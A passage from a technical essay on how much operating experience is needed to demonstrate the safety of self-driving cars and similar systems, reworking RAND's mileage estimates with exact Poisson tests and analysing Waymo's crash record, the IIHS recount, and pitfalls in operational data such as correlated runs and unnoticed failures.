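A regulator could avoid this by requiring less. Kalra and Paddock mention a test of non-inferiority, which requires showing only that the car is not worse than human drivers by more than a small margin. With a margin of 10%, their formula gives about 5 billion miles, instead of 11 billion, for the car that is really 20% safer. A car exactly as safe as a human driver could also pass, but would need about 57 billion miles.

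All these figures assume that the human rate is known and fixed. The sampling error in 32,719 deaths is only about half a percent, and NHTSA's rate for 2025 is almost the same as RAND's for 2013, so the mileages in the table are still about right for the country as a whole. The choice of vehicles matters more, because the 2013 rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and increase every mileage in the deaths column.

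### Recalculating for a car with 80% fewer deaths

A 20% improvement was an illustration, and a car might do much better. If it caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, its rate would be 0.218 per 100 million miles, and RAND's formula for 80% power would give

n = 0.218 × 10⁻⁸ × (2.487 / (0.872 × 10⁻⁸))² ≈ 177 million miles

That cannot be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate. Over 177 million miles, a fleet at the human rate would have 1.93 deaths on average and a chance of e^(−1.93), or about 14.5%, of having none, so even a record of no deaths would give only about 85.5% confidence.

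The error comes from the normal approximation, which replaces the distribution of the death count with a bell curve. This works well for large counts, but the safer car would average only 0.39 deaths in 177 million miles. With no deaths, the bound (x + 1.645√x)/n is zero, so one mile without a death would be enough to show that a car is perfectly safe. Kalra and Paddock restrict the approximation to cases with more than 30 expected failures and refer to an exact method for smaller counts. But at 80% power, the expected count is below 30 when the advantage exceeds about 31%, and their charts extend to 90%.

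An exact test uses the Poisson distribution directly. The assessor first picks the largest number of deaths the fleet can have and still pass, then divides the matching expected count from the previous section by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ to get the required miles. The assessor then calculates how often the safer car, with a fifth as many expected deaths, would pass.

| Deaths allowed | Expected at the human rate | Miles needed | Expected for the safer car | Power |
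|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 0.60 | 55% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 0.95 | 75% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 1.26 | 87% |

For the last row, the chance of two deaths or fewer is

e^(−1.26) × (1 + 1.26 + 1.26²/2) ≈ 0.87

The shortest plan that reaches 80% power therefore requires 578 million miles with at most two deaths, more than three times the approximate answer. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) applies the same criterion to a car's perception system, using the smallest exposure that gives an exact one-sided test 80% power.

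The assessor has to choose the row before the driving starts. Suppose a developer plans a test of 275 million miles, but extends it to 435 million after one death and to 578 million after a second. A fleet no safer than human drivers would then pass about 9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The same method gives exact distances for other advantages, all at 95% confidence and at least 80% power.

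| Fewer deaths than human drivers | RAND's formula | Exact test | Deaths allowed | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion miles | 222 billion miles | 2,337 | 2,418 |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 12.9 billion | 121 | 141 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 177 million | 578 million | 2 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 | 4.7 |

RAND's formula slightly underestimates the required distance when a car's advantage over human drivers is small, and it is badly wrong when the advantage is large. Its main conclusion still holds under the exact calculation, since a car with a small advantage has to drive hundreds of times as far as one with a large advantage. But the exact distance never falls below 275 million miles, because even a perfect car has to drive that far.

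### What RAND concluded and what the retellings left out

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show, before autonomous cars go on sale, that their death and injury rates are low enough. They thought test driving might be able to show this for crash rates, though even that could take years. They called for other methods alongside road testing, including simulation, accelerated testing, trials of particular scenarios and pilot studies, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then. Regulators should therefore plan to collect evidence as the cars come into use and to revise the rules as they learn.

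Kalra (2017) gave an example of such a rule in testimony to Congress, *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*. At the time, a manufacturer with an exemption from federal vehicle standards could sell at most 2,500 exempt vehicles a year, and developers wanted to sell up to 100,000. Kalra suggested starting with a smaller number and raising the cap once the first cars had demonstrated their safety on the road.

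Later accounts left out much of this detail. Fortune (2016) combined the answers into a single range, from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and quoted a remark that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That is true for deaths, but an exact test needs about 3.3 million miles to confirm an 80% advantage in reported crashes and about 8.2 million for reported injuries, provided that the human and machine records count the same events. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* changed RAND's 5 billion miles to 500 billion but kept the estimate that 100 cars would take 225 years to drive them. At that distance, the cars would need more than 22,000 years.

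People often confuse RAND's estimate with another large figure. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives 30 billion miles, but for a car a thousand times safer than a human driver. It also omits the factor of three that 95% confidence requires, because it only multiplies the average time between fatal accidents by 30 miles an hour.

The retellings also tend to leave out the size of the fleet. Kalra pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a RAND newspaper commentary published before the study, that 10,000 cars driving around the clock would cover 275 million miles in about six weeks, and wrote that "widespread deployment will be the true test". Fleets have since grown, and the robotaxi company Waymo had logged about 271 million driverless miles by June 2026.

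### A car known only by its mileage

The centuries of driving have attracted some scorn. In an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, called the 400-year figure "just silly". If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Jones suspected that the study had chosen its numbers to fit its conclusion. (The journal version discloses that Kalra's husband or wife was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, and adds that neither the spouse nor Google had any influence on the work. A finding that test driving could not prove the cars safe would hardly have helped Google.)

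Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that a fleet of 100 cars suits RAND's question, which was whether an assessor could know that a car was safe enough before allowing it on the roads in large numbers. Judging a fleet that has already driven for years is easier. Aviation regulators can see in retrospect that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but when they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers find the design defects. A fleet of 100,000 cars would accumulate the miles quickly, but the public would bear the risk in the meantime.

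Jones also argued that self-driving cars would avoid the crashes caused by alcohol and speeding. Kalra testified that alcohol was involved in 29% of fatal crashes, though it did not necessarily cause all of them. Even if a self-driving car prevented all those deaths and was otherwise as dangerous as a human driver, an exact test would need nearly 6 billion miles to confirm that it was safer. Jones's argument is a reason to expect safer cars, but an assessor would still have to check for new kinds of crash, such as those that happen when passengers trust the system too much.

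A more serious objection, which Strigini shares, is that the calculation ignores everything about the car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions when building a self-driving car, so an assessor who has examined the design has grounds for some confidence before the first mile. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found that accounting for this confidence could lower the 275 million miles to 69 million or raise it to 476 million, depending on how strongly the assessor believed beforehand that the car had met a much stricter safety goal.

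Bishop (2016), another expert on the same list, had argued years earlier in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* that deaths were the wrong thing to count. Seat belts and airbags will still prevent many deaths when a computer is driving, so crashes may be the more useful measure. By Bishop's reading of RAND's chart, 100 cars could show that they match the human crash rate in a year of ordinary driving, about a million miles in total. That distance is enough only if the cars have no crashes, and the result applies to deaths only if crashes of self-driving cars are about as likely to be fatal as other crashes.

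Strigini nevertheless defends the RAND calculation as a check on exaggerated claims. The calculation counts every mile as evidence because it assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change. Developers keep modifying their cars, however, and Kalra and Paddock note that this may add to the miles required. If a developer's mileage is too low to support a claim even under the most favourable assumptions, it is also too low when those assumptions fail, and the developer has to say what other evidence supports the claim. The 1.3 million miles that Google had driven by 2015 were less than 0.5% of the distance needed to show that its cars matched the human death rate, even if the cars had never changed.

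## How a fleet accumulates experience: Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, now carries paying passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars took more than two years to cover their first million driverless miles, a total the company announced in February 2023 (Waymo, 2023). By mid-2026 the fleet was covering a million miles in less than two days.

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, a company study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, counted 7.1 million driverless miles by October 2023. The total was about 50 million at the end of 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. It had reached 127 million by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million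 Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Figures for later dates come from Waymo.

| Up to the end of | Total driverless miles | Average miles a week since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | |
| December 2024 | 50 million | 0.7 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 2.0 million |
| December 2025 | 171 million | 3.3 million |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 3.8 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 3.9 million |

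Waymo published the June figure, its latest, on 24 September 2026. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars drove all but 7 million of those miles in 32 months.

Waymo's fleet accumulates miles faster than the one RAND assumed because it has more cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a notice opening an investigation into a crash, put the fleet at about 3,067 vehicles in January 2026. At 4 million miles a week, each car averages roughly 180 miles a day, compared with the 600 RAND assumed. The fleet had grown by May, when a recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. At that weekly mileage, Waymo's cars cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

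Because of this rapid growth, the cars drove more than 80% of their total distance after the start of 2025. Waymo pools the data from every software version they ran.

### Three serious crashes against 58 expected

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Up to June 2026, it reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, a difference of 55. Dividing 55 by the unrounded reduction, 94.8%, gives 58 expected crashes, so Waymo's cars had three. The percentages for individual cities imply that one was around Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

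Three is a small count, so chance could have moved it a good deal. The usual 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end. If Waymo's true rate had led to an average of 8.77 serious crashes over this distance, there would have been a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. If the average had been 0.62, there would have been a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more. Comparing each with the 58 expected gives the limits of the reduction:

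1 − 8.77/58 ≈ 85%

1 − 0.62/58 ≈ 99%

This calculation treats the 58 as exact. Waymo's method also allows for chance in the human crash count, but that makes little difference because the human figures come from billions of miles of driving. In an experiment with its airbag data, Waymo found that the interval hardly changed once the human record exceeded 100 million miles. A systematic error in the benchmark would matter more, but the human rate would need to be more than six times too high before the interval included the possibility of no improvement.

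The count of three may be too low. Waymo uses the police report to decide whether a crash was serious, and marks the crash "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from June 2026 that describes a speeding SUV hitting a stationary Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Nine months earlier, a motorcyclist had died after hitting a Waymo in Tempe. Both crashes were in the Phoenix area, where Waymo's figures imply only one serious crash, so at least one of the two seems to be missing. The police may have graded the Scottsdale injuries as less serious, or their report may not have arrived.

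The previous release points to the same possible delay. Waymo (2026) reported 47 fewer serious crashes than expected up to March, a 94% reduction, which implies three crashes where 50 were expected. Over the next 51 million miles, the expected number rose by eight while Waymo's count stayed at three. Even if the true count were six, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%.

Further serious crashes have happened since June. The Machine Record reports one in Los Angeles in September, when a speeding SUV on the wrong side of the road hit a Waymo head-on, and another in Atlanta in October, when a speeding car hit an SUV and then a Waymo. In both crashes, the people with alleged serious injuries were in the speeding vehicle. Waymo had recorded no serious crashes in either city up to June. In Atlanta that was weak evidence of safety, because human drivers would have had only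 about two over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The figure of 58 expected crashes depends on several choices about which human driving to use for comparison. Waymo starts with police records and mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate, and keeps only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Crash rates are generally higher in dense districts, so a plain county average would be too lenient a standard for quiet suburbs and too strict for city centres.

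The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because the Waymo figure does too. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A Waymo car that drives 100 miles and then hits somebody else's car has the same record as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

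People also report a smaller share of their crashes than Waymo does, which biases the comparison. Until June 2025, federal rules required Waymo to report almost any contact, and in 41% of the vehicle collisions it has reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile an hour. NHTSA estimates that human drivers fail to report about 32% of crashes that injure someone, so Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68. This raises the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers from about 700 to 1,024. Waymo's cars had 183, so the reduction rises from 74% to 82%. Waymo makes no correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, for which it has no reliable estimate of underreporting.

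The effect of local benchmarks is clearest when the cities are side by side.

| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 9 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

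Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. San Francisco shows the largest reduction because its human benchmark is more than three times that of Phoenix, even though Waymo's cars have slightly more injury crashes there. The overall result depends most on the San Francisco benchmark, which supplies more than half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes.

The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is suitable for judging whether Waymo's cars improve on existing traffic, but it sets a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver would. Waymo's cars are newer than most, but their age explains little of the gap with human drivers. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, found 92% fewer bodily injury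 claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models.

### The IIHS recount

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS addressed the reporting problem by removing the Waymo crashes that a human driver would not have reported, rather than estimating the human crashes missing from police records.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records on driverless and supervised test vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped about a quarter of these, mostly because the incident happened on private property, a person was driving, or nothing that counted as a crash had occurred. They read the accounts of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

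Those 64 crashes over 50 million miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles over 222 billion miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%). Most of the human driving was in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but weighting the cities by Waymo's mileage would change the reduction only slightly, to 67%.

The researchers read crash accounts to judge which crashes were too minor to report, and these subjective judgments greatly affect the result. If they had kept every driverless Waymo crash in their sample, the cars would have appeared to crash 83% more often than people. But to erase the cars' advantage, the researchers would need to have misjudged about 140 of the 308 driverless crashes they considered too minor to report. They counted "maybe" reportable crashes as reportable to avoid favoring the cars. Across all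 companies, only 16% of the crashes they coded as not reportable have any mention of the police in the federal data.

The results for individual cities are less certain. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. The exact confidence interval runs from 87% fewer crashes to nearly four times as many, so the figure doesn't show whether Waymo crashed more or less often than human drivers would have. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by the company's own count.

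The evidence from San Francisco is weaker. Waymo had 25 crashes there against about 38 expected, a reduction of about a third, but an exact interval for the reduction runs from 4% to 58%. Wrongly leaving 13 crashes out of Waymo's count would be enough to explain the whole reduction. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the weak result may reflect inconsistencies in deciding which crashes are reportable. Geography may also have contributed, because the human figures cover Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself. The official mileage estimate for the area also rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024 while the number of crashes barely changed, which lowered the human crash rate. With the 2023 mileage, the reduction would have been 41%.

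The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two further limits. The findings do not cover freeways, because Waymo's cars did not use them during the study. Empty cars also have no occupants to injure, and nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Of those, 81% were in crashes that damaged only property, compared with 55% of the occupied cars.

A rough calculation gives the size of that bias. If crashes with unknown injuries are counted as injury crashes for both groups, Waymo had 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The reduction would have been about 66% if its empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as its occupied ones. Waymo points out that airbags fire even in empty cars, and that its airbag crashes are down by 82%, as much as its injury crashes. So empty cars probably explain some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it.

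The study's crash coding was independent, but its mileage data came from Waymo. No other company publishes its mileage in comparable detail, and federal rules do not require companies to report it. Teoh and Kidd had also co-written a checklist of good practice for such studies with Waymo researchers. IIHS wants mileage reporting to be mandatory, partly because reading every crash account by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

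### Which crashes the cars avoid

The overall reduction is 82%, but it varies widely by type of crash. The table gives Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury up to June 2026.

| Kind of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
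| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Following on from another collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of the expected injury crashes but almost half of Waymo's. The IIHS data, which separate striking cars from struck ones, help explain why. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40% less often, but the uncertainty interval for that figure includes no difference. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counted 24 crashes in which the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light.

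An autonomous car can avoid its own mistakes far more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind by a speeding driver. As the cars improve, other people's errors will cause a growing share of the remaining crashes, and better software can do less to prevent those. The reduction in crashes would also be smaller on roads where rear-end collisions make up more of the danger.

### Why the record on deaths is still inconclusive

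Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it does not think its fleet has driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The fleet has driven almost 275 million miles, which is enough only if there have been no deaths.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. At least three have happened since:

- In January 2025, a multi-car collision in San Francisco killed a man. NBC Bay Area reported that another vehicle had run into the back of a Waymo. According to Hastings and Hastings, a law firm, a Tesla travelling at about 98 miles an hour had hit several cars waiting at a red light, including the empty Waymo.
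- In September 2025, a motorcycle hit the rear corner of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn in Tempe. A passing car then struck the fallen rider and drove off. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the account that Waymo gave the regulator.
- In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, according to Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) placed the Waymo in the opposite lane, and Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, described it as empty and slowing.

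According to these accounts, other drivers set off all three crashes. The deaths still belong in the comparison because the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault. But the Dallas crash happened after June and outside the five areas in Waymo's mileage figures, so the known count for the 271.3 million miles is two.

Whether two fatal crashes is low depends on the benchmark. RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles implies about three deaths over this distance, and a fleet with that rate would have a 43% chance of two or fewer. However, RAND's rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while the Waymo count includes every fatal crash in which one of its cars played any part. The IIHS data are a closer match. In the study's urban areas, away from freeways, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100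 million. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes, with a 6% chance of two or fewer.

That is suggestive, but it falls just short of the 95% standard. The ceiling on Waymo's rate would drop below the IIHS benchmark at 286 million miles, which the fleet probably passed in late July 2026. If the Dallas death counted, the fleet would need about 351 million miles. One crash or a few weeks of driving can change the conclusion, so it is not yet worth much. The benchmark also includes motorcycles and lorries, and it covers a different mix of places and years from Waymo's driving.

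Against RAND's benchmark, the test for a car with 80% fewer deaths allowed two deaths in 578 million miles. At its present pace of 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance around December 2027, or in mid-2027 if it averaged 6 million. Two deaths are already on record, so a third would raise the required distance to 711 million miles, which the fleet would reach in August 2028 at the present pace.

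Those dates assume that the cars prevent 80% of deaths. All three fatal crashes began with a collision from behind or between other road users, the types of collision where Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is smallest. If the cars prevented only half of deaths, the exact test would need 1.8 billion miles, and at 4 million miles a week the fleet would not reach that total until late 2033.

### Why a larger fleet does not shorten every wait

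A large fleet can demonstrate a given failure rate sooner than a small one. But someone responsible for the whole fleet may care more about how many failures to expect next year, and adding cars does not help show that this number will be low.

Suppose a fleet of M cars, each driving d miles a year, has operated for R years without a failure. Its exposure is MdR miles, so by the rule of three the 95% ceiling on its failure rate is 3/(MdR). If the fleet stays the same size for a further period T, it will drive MdT miles, and the ceiling on the expected number of failures is

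(3 / MdR) × MdT = 3T/R

The number of cars and the distance each one drives both cancel out. To bring the ceiling below one expected failure in the coming year, the fleet needs at least three years without a failure, whether it has 100 cars or 100,000. A fleet ten times larger collects evidence ten times as fast but also has ten times as many chances to fail. The same holds for a company that runs thousands of copies of an AI agent.

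Less than one expected failure is a fairly weak assurance, since a fleet with one expected failure still has a 63% chance of at least one. For a 95% chance of a year without failures, the expected number must be about 0.05, which requires a clean record of 58 years. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gave 19 years for the same chance, but it starts from a prior.

Failures also increase the operating experience needed to demonstrate a given failure rate. After two failures, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3. Waymo has had two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, which is about 16 months of driving at its current pace. At that pace, the upper bound on its expected number of fatal crashes over the next year is nearly five.

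Growth makes the problem worse because the record comes from a smaller fleet than the one whose failures it is used to predict. If annual mileage doubles every year, each year adds about as many miles as all earlier years combined. Even with no failures so far, the upper confidence limit on expected failures in the coming year is then always about three. To keep that limit below one, annual mileage can grow by no more than a third each year.

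## Checking that past operation predicts future operation

Using the formulas so far requires assuming that every recorded mile or task is a fair sample of future operation and that the log contains every failure. Real records violate these assumptions in several ways, most of which make a system look safer than it is. An assessor should check for each problem before using the formulas.

| Problem | Sign of it | Correction |
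|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions change | Future work includes inputs that are rare or missing in the record | Weight each condition by its share of future use |
| Runs resemble one another | Most runs come from a few users, places or templates | Divide the exposure by the design effect |
| Failures go unnoticed | Nobody checked most results, or people found failures late and by accident | Lengthen the record in proportion to the misses |
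| A person prevented failures | The log contains refused approvals or takeovers | Reconstruct what would have happened, and count it |
| The log is too coarse | Failures have no recorded type | Calculate for every possible mix of types and take the worst result |
| The system changes | Several versions contributed to the record | Restart, or discount the old exposure |

### Conditions missing from the record

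Ladkin and Littlewood use an example to show why future inputs have to match past ones exactly. A piece of critical software has a maintenance mode that lets engineers inspect its internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the software does not do its normal job while in this mode. The developer leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history because they are not ordinary use. A customer who does not know about the mode then installs the software in a plant that occasionally produces that combination. The software fails whenever this happens, even though the plant's inputs otherwise match the historical ones.

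If a combination of inputs that always causes a failure turns up once in 10,000 runs in a new setting, the failure rate there is at least 1 in 10,000, even after a billion clean runs elsewhere. For an AI agent, the combination might include a file format or a type of account that none of its earlier users had.

An operating record also can't show that a system depends on a condition that never varied during operation. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the program did not use them. The assessors discovered the dependence only by switching on a GPS jammer, after which the program soon stopped working properly.

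Software that remembers earlier inputs is harder still to assess. Ladkin and Littlewood consider a client whose operating system has run for about 100 million hours without a failure. The system's behaviour can depend on everything since it last started, so the relevant input is the whole sequence from start-up to shut-down, which will almost never recur. They accept the usual formulas for software that returns to a fixed starting state after each job. By the same reasoning, if an agent carries notes from one task to the next, either it needs to be reset between tasks or the unit of exposure needs to be the whole period between resets.

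According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only if it involved an identical system under identical conditions. This requirement would rule out almost every operating record. They think one can reasonably object that it is too strict. A small change occasionally ruins a system's reliability but usually does not, so the earlier experience still provides some evidence.

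One way to use that experience is to divide the record by condition. If condition i makes up a share wᵢ of future use and the system fails in it at a rate qᵢ, the future failure rate is

w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

Suppose a fleet has driven 300 million miles without a death, of which 285 million were in quiet suburbs and 15 million in dense city centres. The rule of three gives a ceiling of one death per 100 million miles for that mix. The company now plans to do half its driving in city centres. A clean record allows for about three expected deaths at 95% confidence, and in the worst case all three belong to the condition with the least exposure relative to its future share. The effective exposure is therefore the smallest value of

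miles driven in the condition / its share of future miles

For city centres this is 15 million divided by 0.5, or 30 million miles, so the ceiling rises to ten deaths per 100 million miles. Driving another 15 million miles in city centres would halve that ceiling, but even 100 million more in the suburbs would not lower it.

If the record contains no exposure to a condition, the assessor has to allow for the possibility that the system fails every time it meets that condition, as the maintenance-mode software did. Waymo's cities have almost no snow, for example, so its mileage is very weak evidence about driving in snow. But the assessor can't divide the record into ever more categories, because some will end up nearly empty. Before looking at the results, the assessor should choose the categories that engineers expect to affect the failure rate.

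Testers can also benefit from the mismatch. Salako and colleagues show that if a test contains more of the difficult demands than real use does, and everything else is the same, the failure rate in the test will be at least as high as in use. A test without failures is then conservative evidence, provided the testers correctly judged which demands are difficult.

### Many runs from few users

Runs under the right conditions may still provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. If an agent handles one person's files correctly on Monday, it will probably handle them correctly on Tuesday, so the second session adds less information than a session with a new user.

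Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. For runs in clusters of m, with a correlation r between the results in the same cluster, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)r

and the effective exposure is the number of runs divided by it. Suppose 3,000 users have each completed 100 sessions with an agent, and none of the 300,000 sessions contained a failure. If r is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, and the sessions are worth about 50,000 independent ones. The ceiling on the failure rate is then about 6 in 100,000, instead of 1 in 100,000.

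If the agent fails only for a few users, perhaps those with an unusual folder structure, the correlation r is roughly the failure rate among those users. With r = 0.05, the agent would fail in about 5% of an affected user's sessions. That user would almost certainly have seen a failure within 100 sessions, and none of the 3,000 users did. By the rule of three, at most about 1 user in 1,000 is affected. Multiplying by 5% gives an overall rate of at most about 5 failures in 100,000 sessions, close to the figure from the design effect.

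More sessions with the same users add little effective exposure. If each user completed 200 sessions, the effective exposure would rise only from 50,000 to 55,000, and no number of further sessions could raise it above 60,000. Doubling the number of users would double the effective exposure. The assessor can't estimate r from a record with no failures, because every result is the same. Instead, the assessor has to look at how milder failures cluster or try several values of r.

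Even a slight suspicion that test runs are correlated can greatly weaken the conclusions drawn from them. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed. They used *conservative Bayesian inference*, which means drawing the least favourable conclusion consistent with the prior claims an assessor can defend. In one example, software has passed 100,000 tests, and the assessor already had some confidence that its failure probability was no more than 1 in 100,000. If the tests are certainly independent, the assessor can be 99% sure that the failure probability is below 4.7 in 100,000. If there is a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the assessor can be 99% sure only that it is below 1 in 10.

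The ceiling jumps because in the worst case, where every test result repeats the first, even unreliable software is likely to produce a clean record. Software that fails one time in ten then has a 90% chance of passing every test, whereas software that fails once in 100,000 runs has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests. As testing continues, the 37% shrinks towards zero while the 90% stays the same, so a longer clean record can eventually make the assessor less confident. In practice, results could repeat because all the test inputs are easy, or because the program that checks the answers is broken.

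A few failures can help because they rule out perfect correlation, although the assessor then needs many more clean runs. It also helps if the software might be fault-free. If an assessor believes that reactor protection software has a 70% chance of being fault-free, more clean tests never reduce confidence. However, with a 5% suspicion of correlation, that confidence levels off at about 93%. Salako and Zhao do not expect driving software to be fault-free, and it would be hard to argue that an AI agent is.

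The ceiling of 1 in 10 is a worst case, since test results may not be perfectly correlated. But it suggests that after 100,000 tests without a failure, checking that the inputs are varied and that the checker works may be a better use of the testing budget than another 100,000 tests of the same kind.

### Failures that nobody noticed

If the people or programs checking a system notice only a fraction d of its failures, a system with failure rate p will have recorded failures at a rate of pd. The clean record needed for 95% confidence is then

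n = 3 / (pd)

To demonstrate a failure rate of no more than 1 in 100,000 tasks, a system usually needs to complete 300,000 tasks with no observed failures. That number rises to 600,000 if the checkers notice only half of all failures, and to 3 million if they notice a tenth.

An assessor can estimate d by planting known failures among the results and counting how many the checkers find. If they find all 20 of 20, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that they would find at least 86% of such failures, which raises the requirement to about 350,000 clean tasks. (The two 95% statements hold together with at least 90% confidence.)

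The planted failures have to resemble real ones. A checker that detects every emptied folder may always miss one altered figure in a spreadsheet, and no record is long enough to show that a kind of failure is rare if its d is zero. One failure can also mask another, as Ladkin and Littlewood point out. If an agent deletes the wrong file and then crashes, the log may record only the crash. Estimating d separately for each serious kind of failure is therefore better than using one average.

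### Failures that a person prevented

A supervised record describes the system and its supervisor working together, so before the supervisor is removed, the assessor has to work out what would have happened without them. This also applies to partial supervision, such as Waymo's, whose cars can ask a remote worker for information in unusual situations. Waymo's crash record therefore reflects driving with that help available.

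Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, set out a procedure for judging the decisions of a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre and nothing else intervenes, the analyst can usually tell from what happened next whether that was right. An intervention is harder to judge because it changes what happens next, and a car that brakes and doesn't crash may not have needed to brake. The analyst therefore has to use the data logged just before the intervention to simulate the planned manoeuvre, including how other road users might have reacted. Salako and Muhammad warn that the answer depends on the simulation and may not be definitive.

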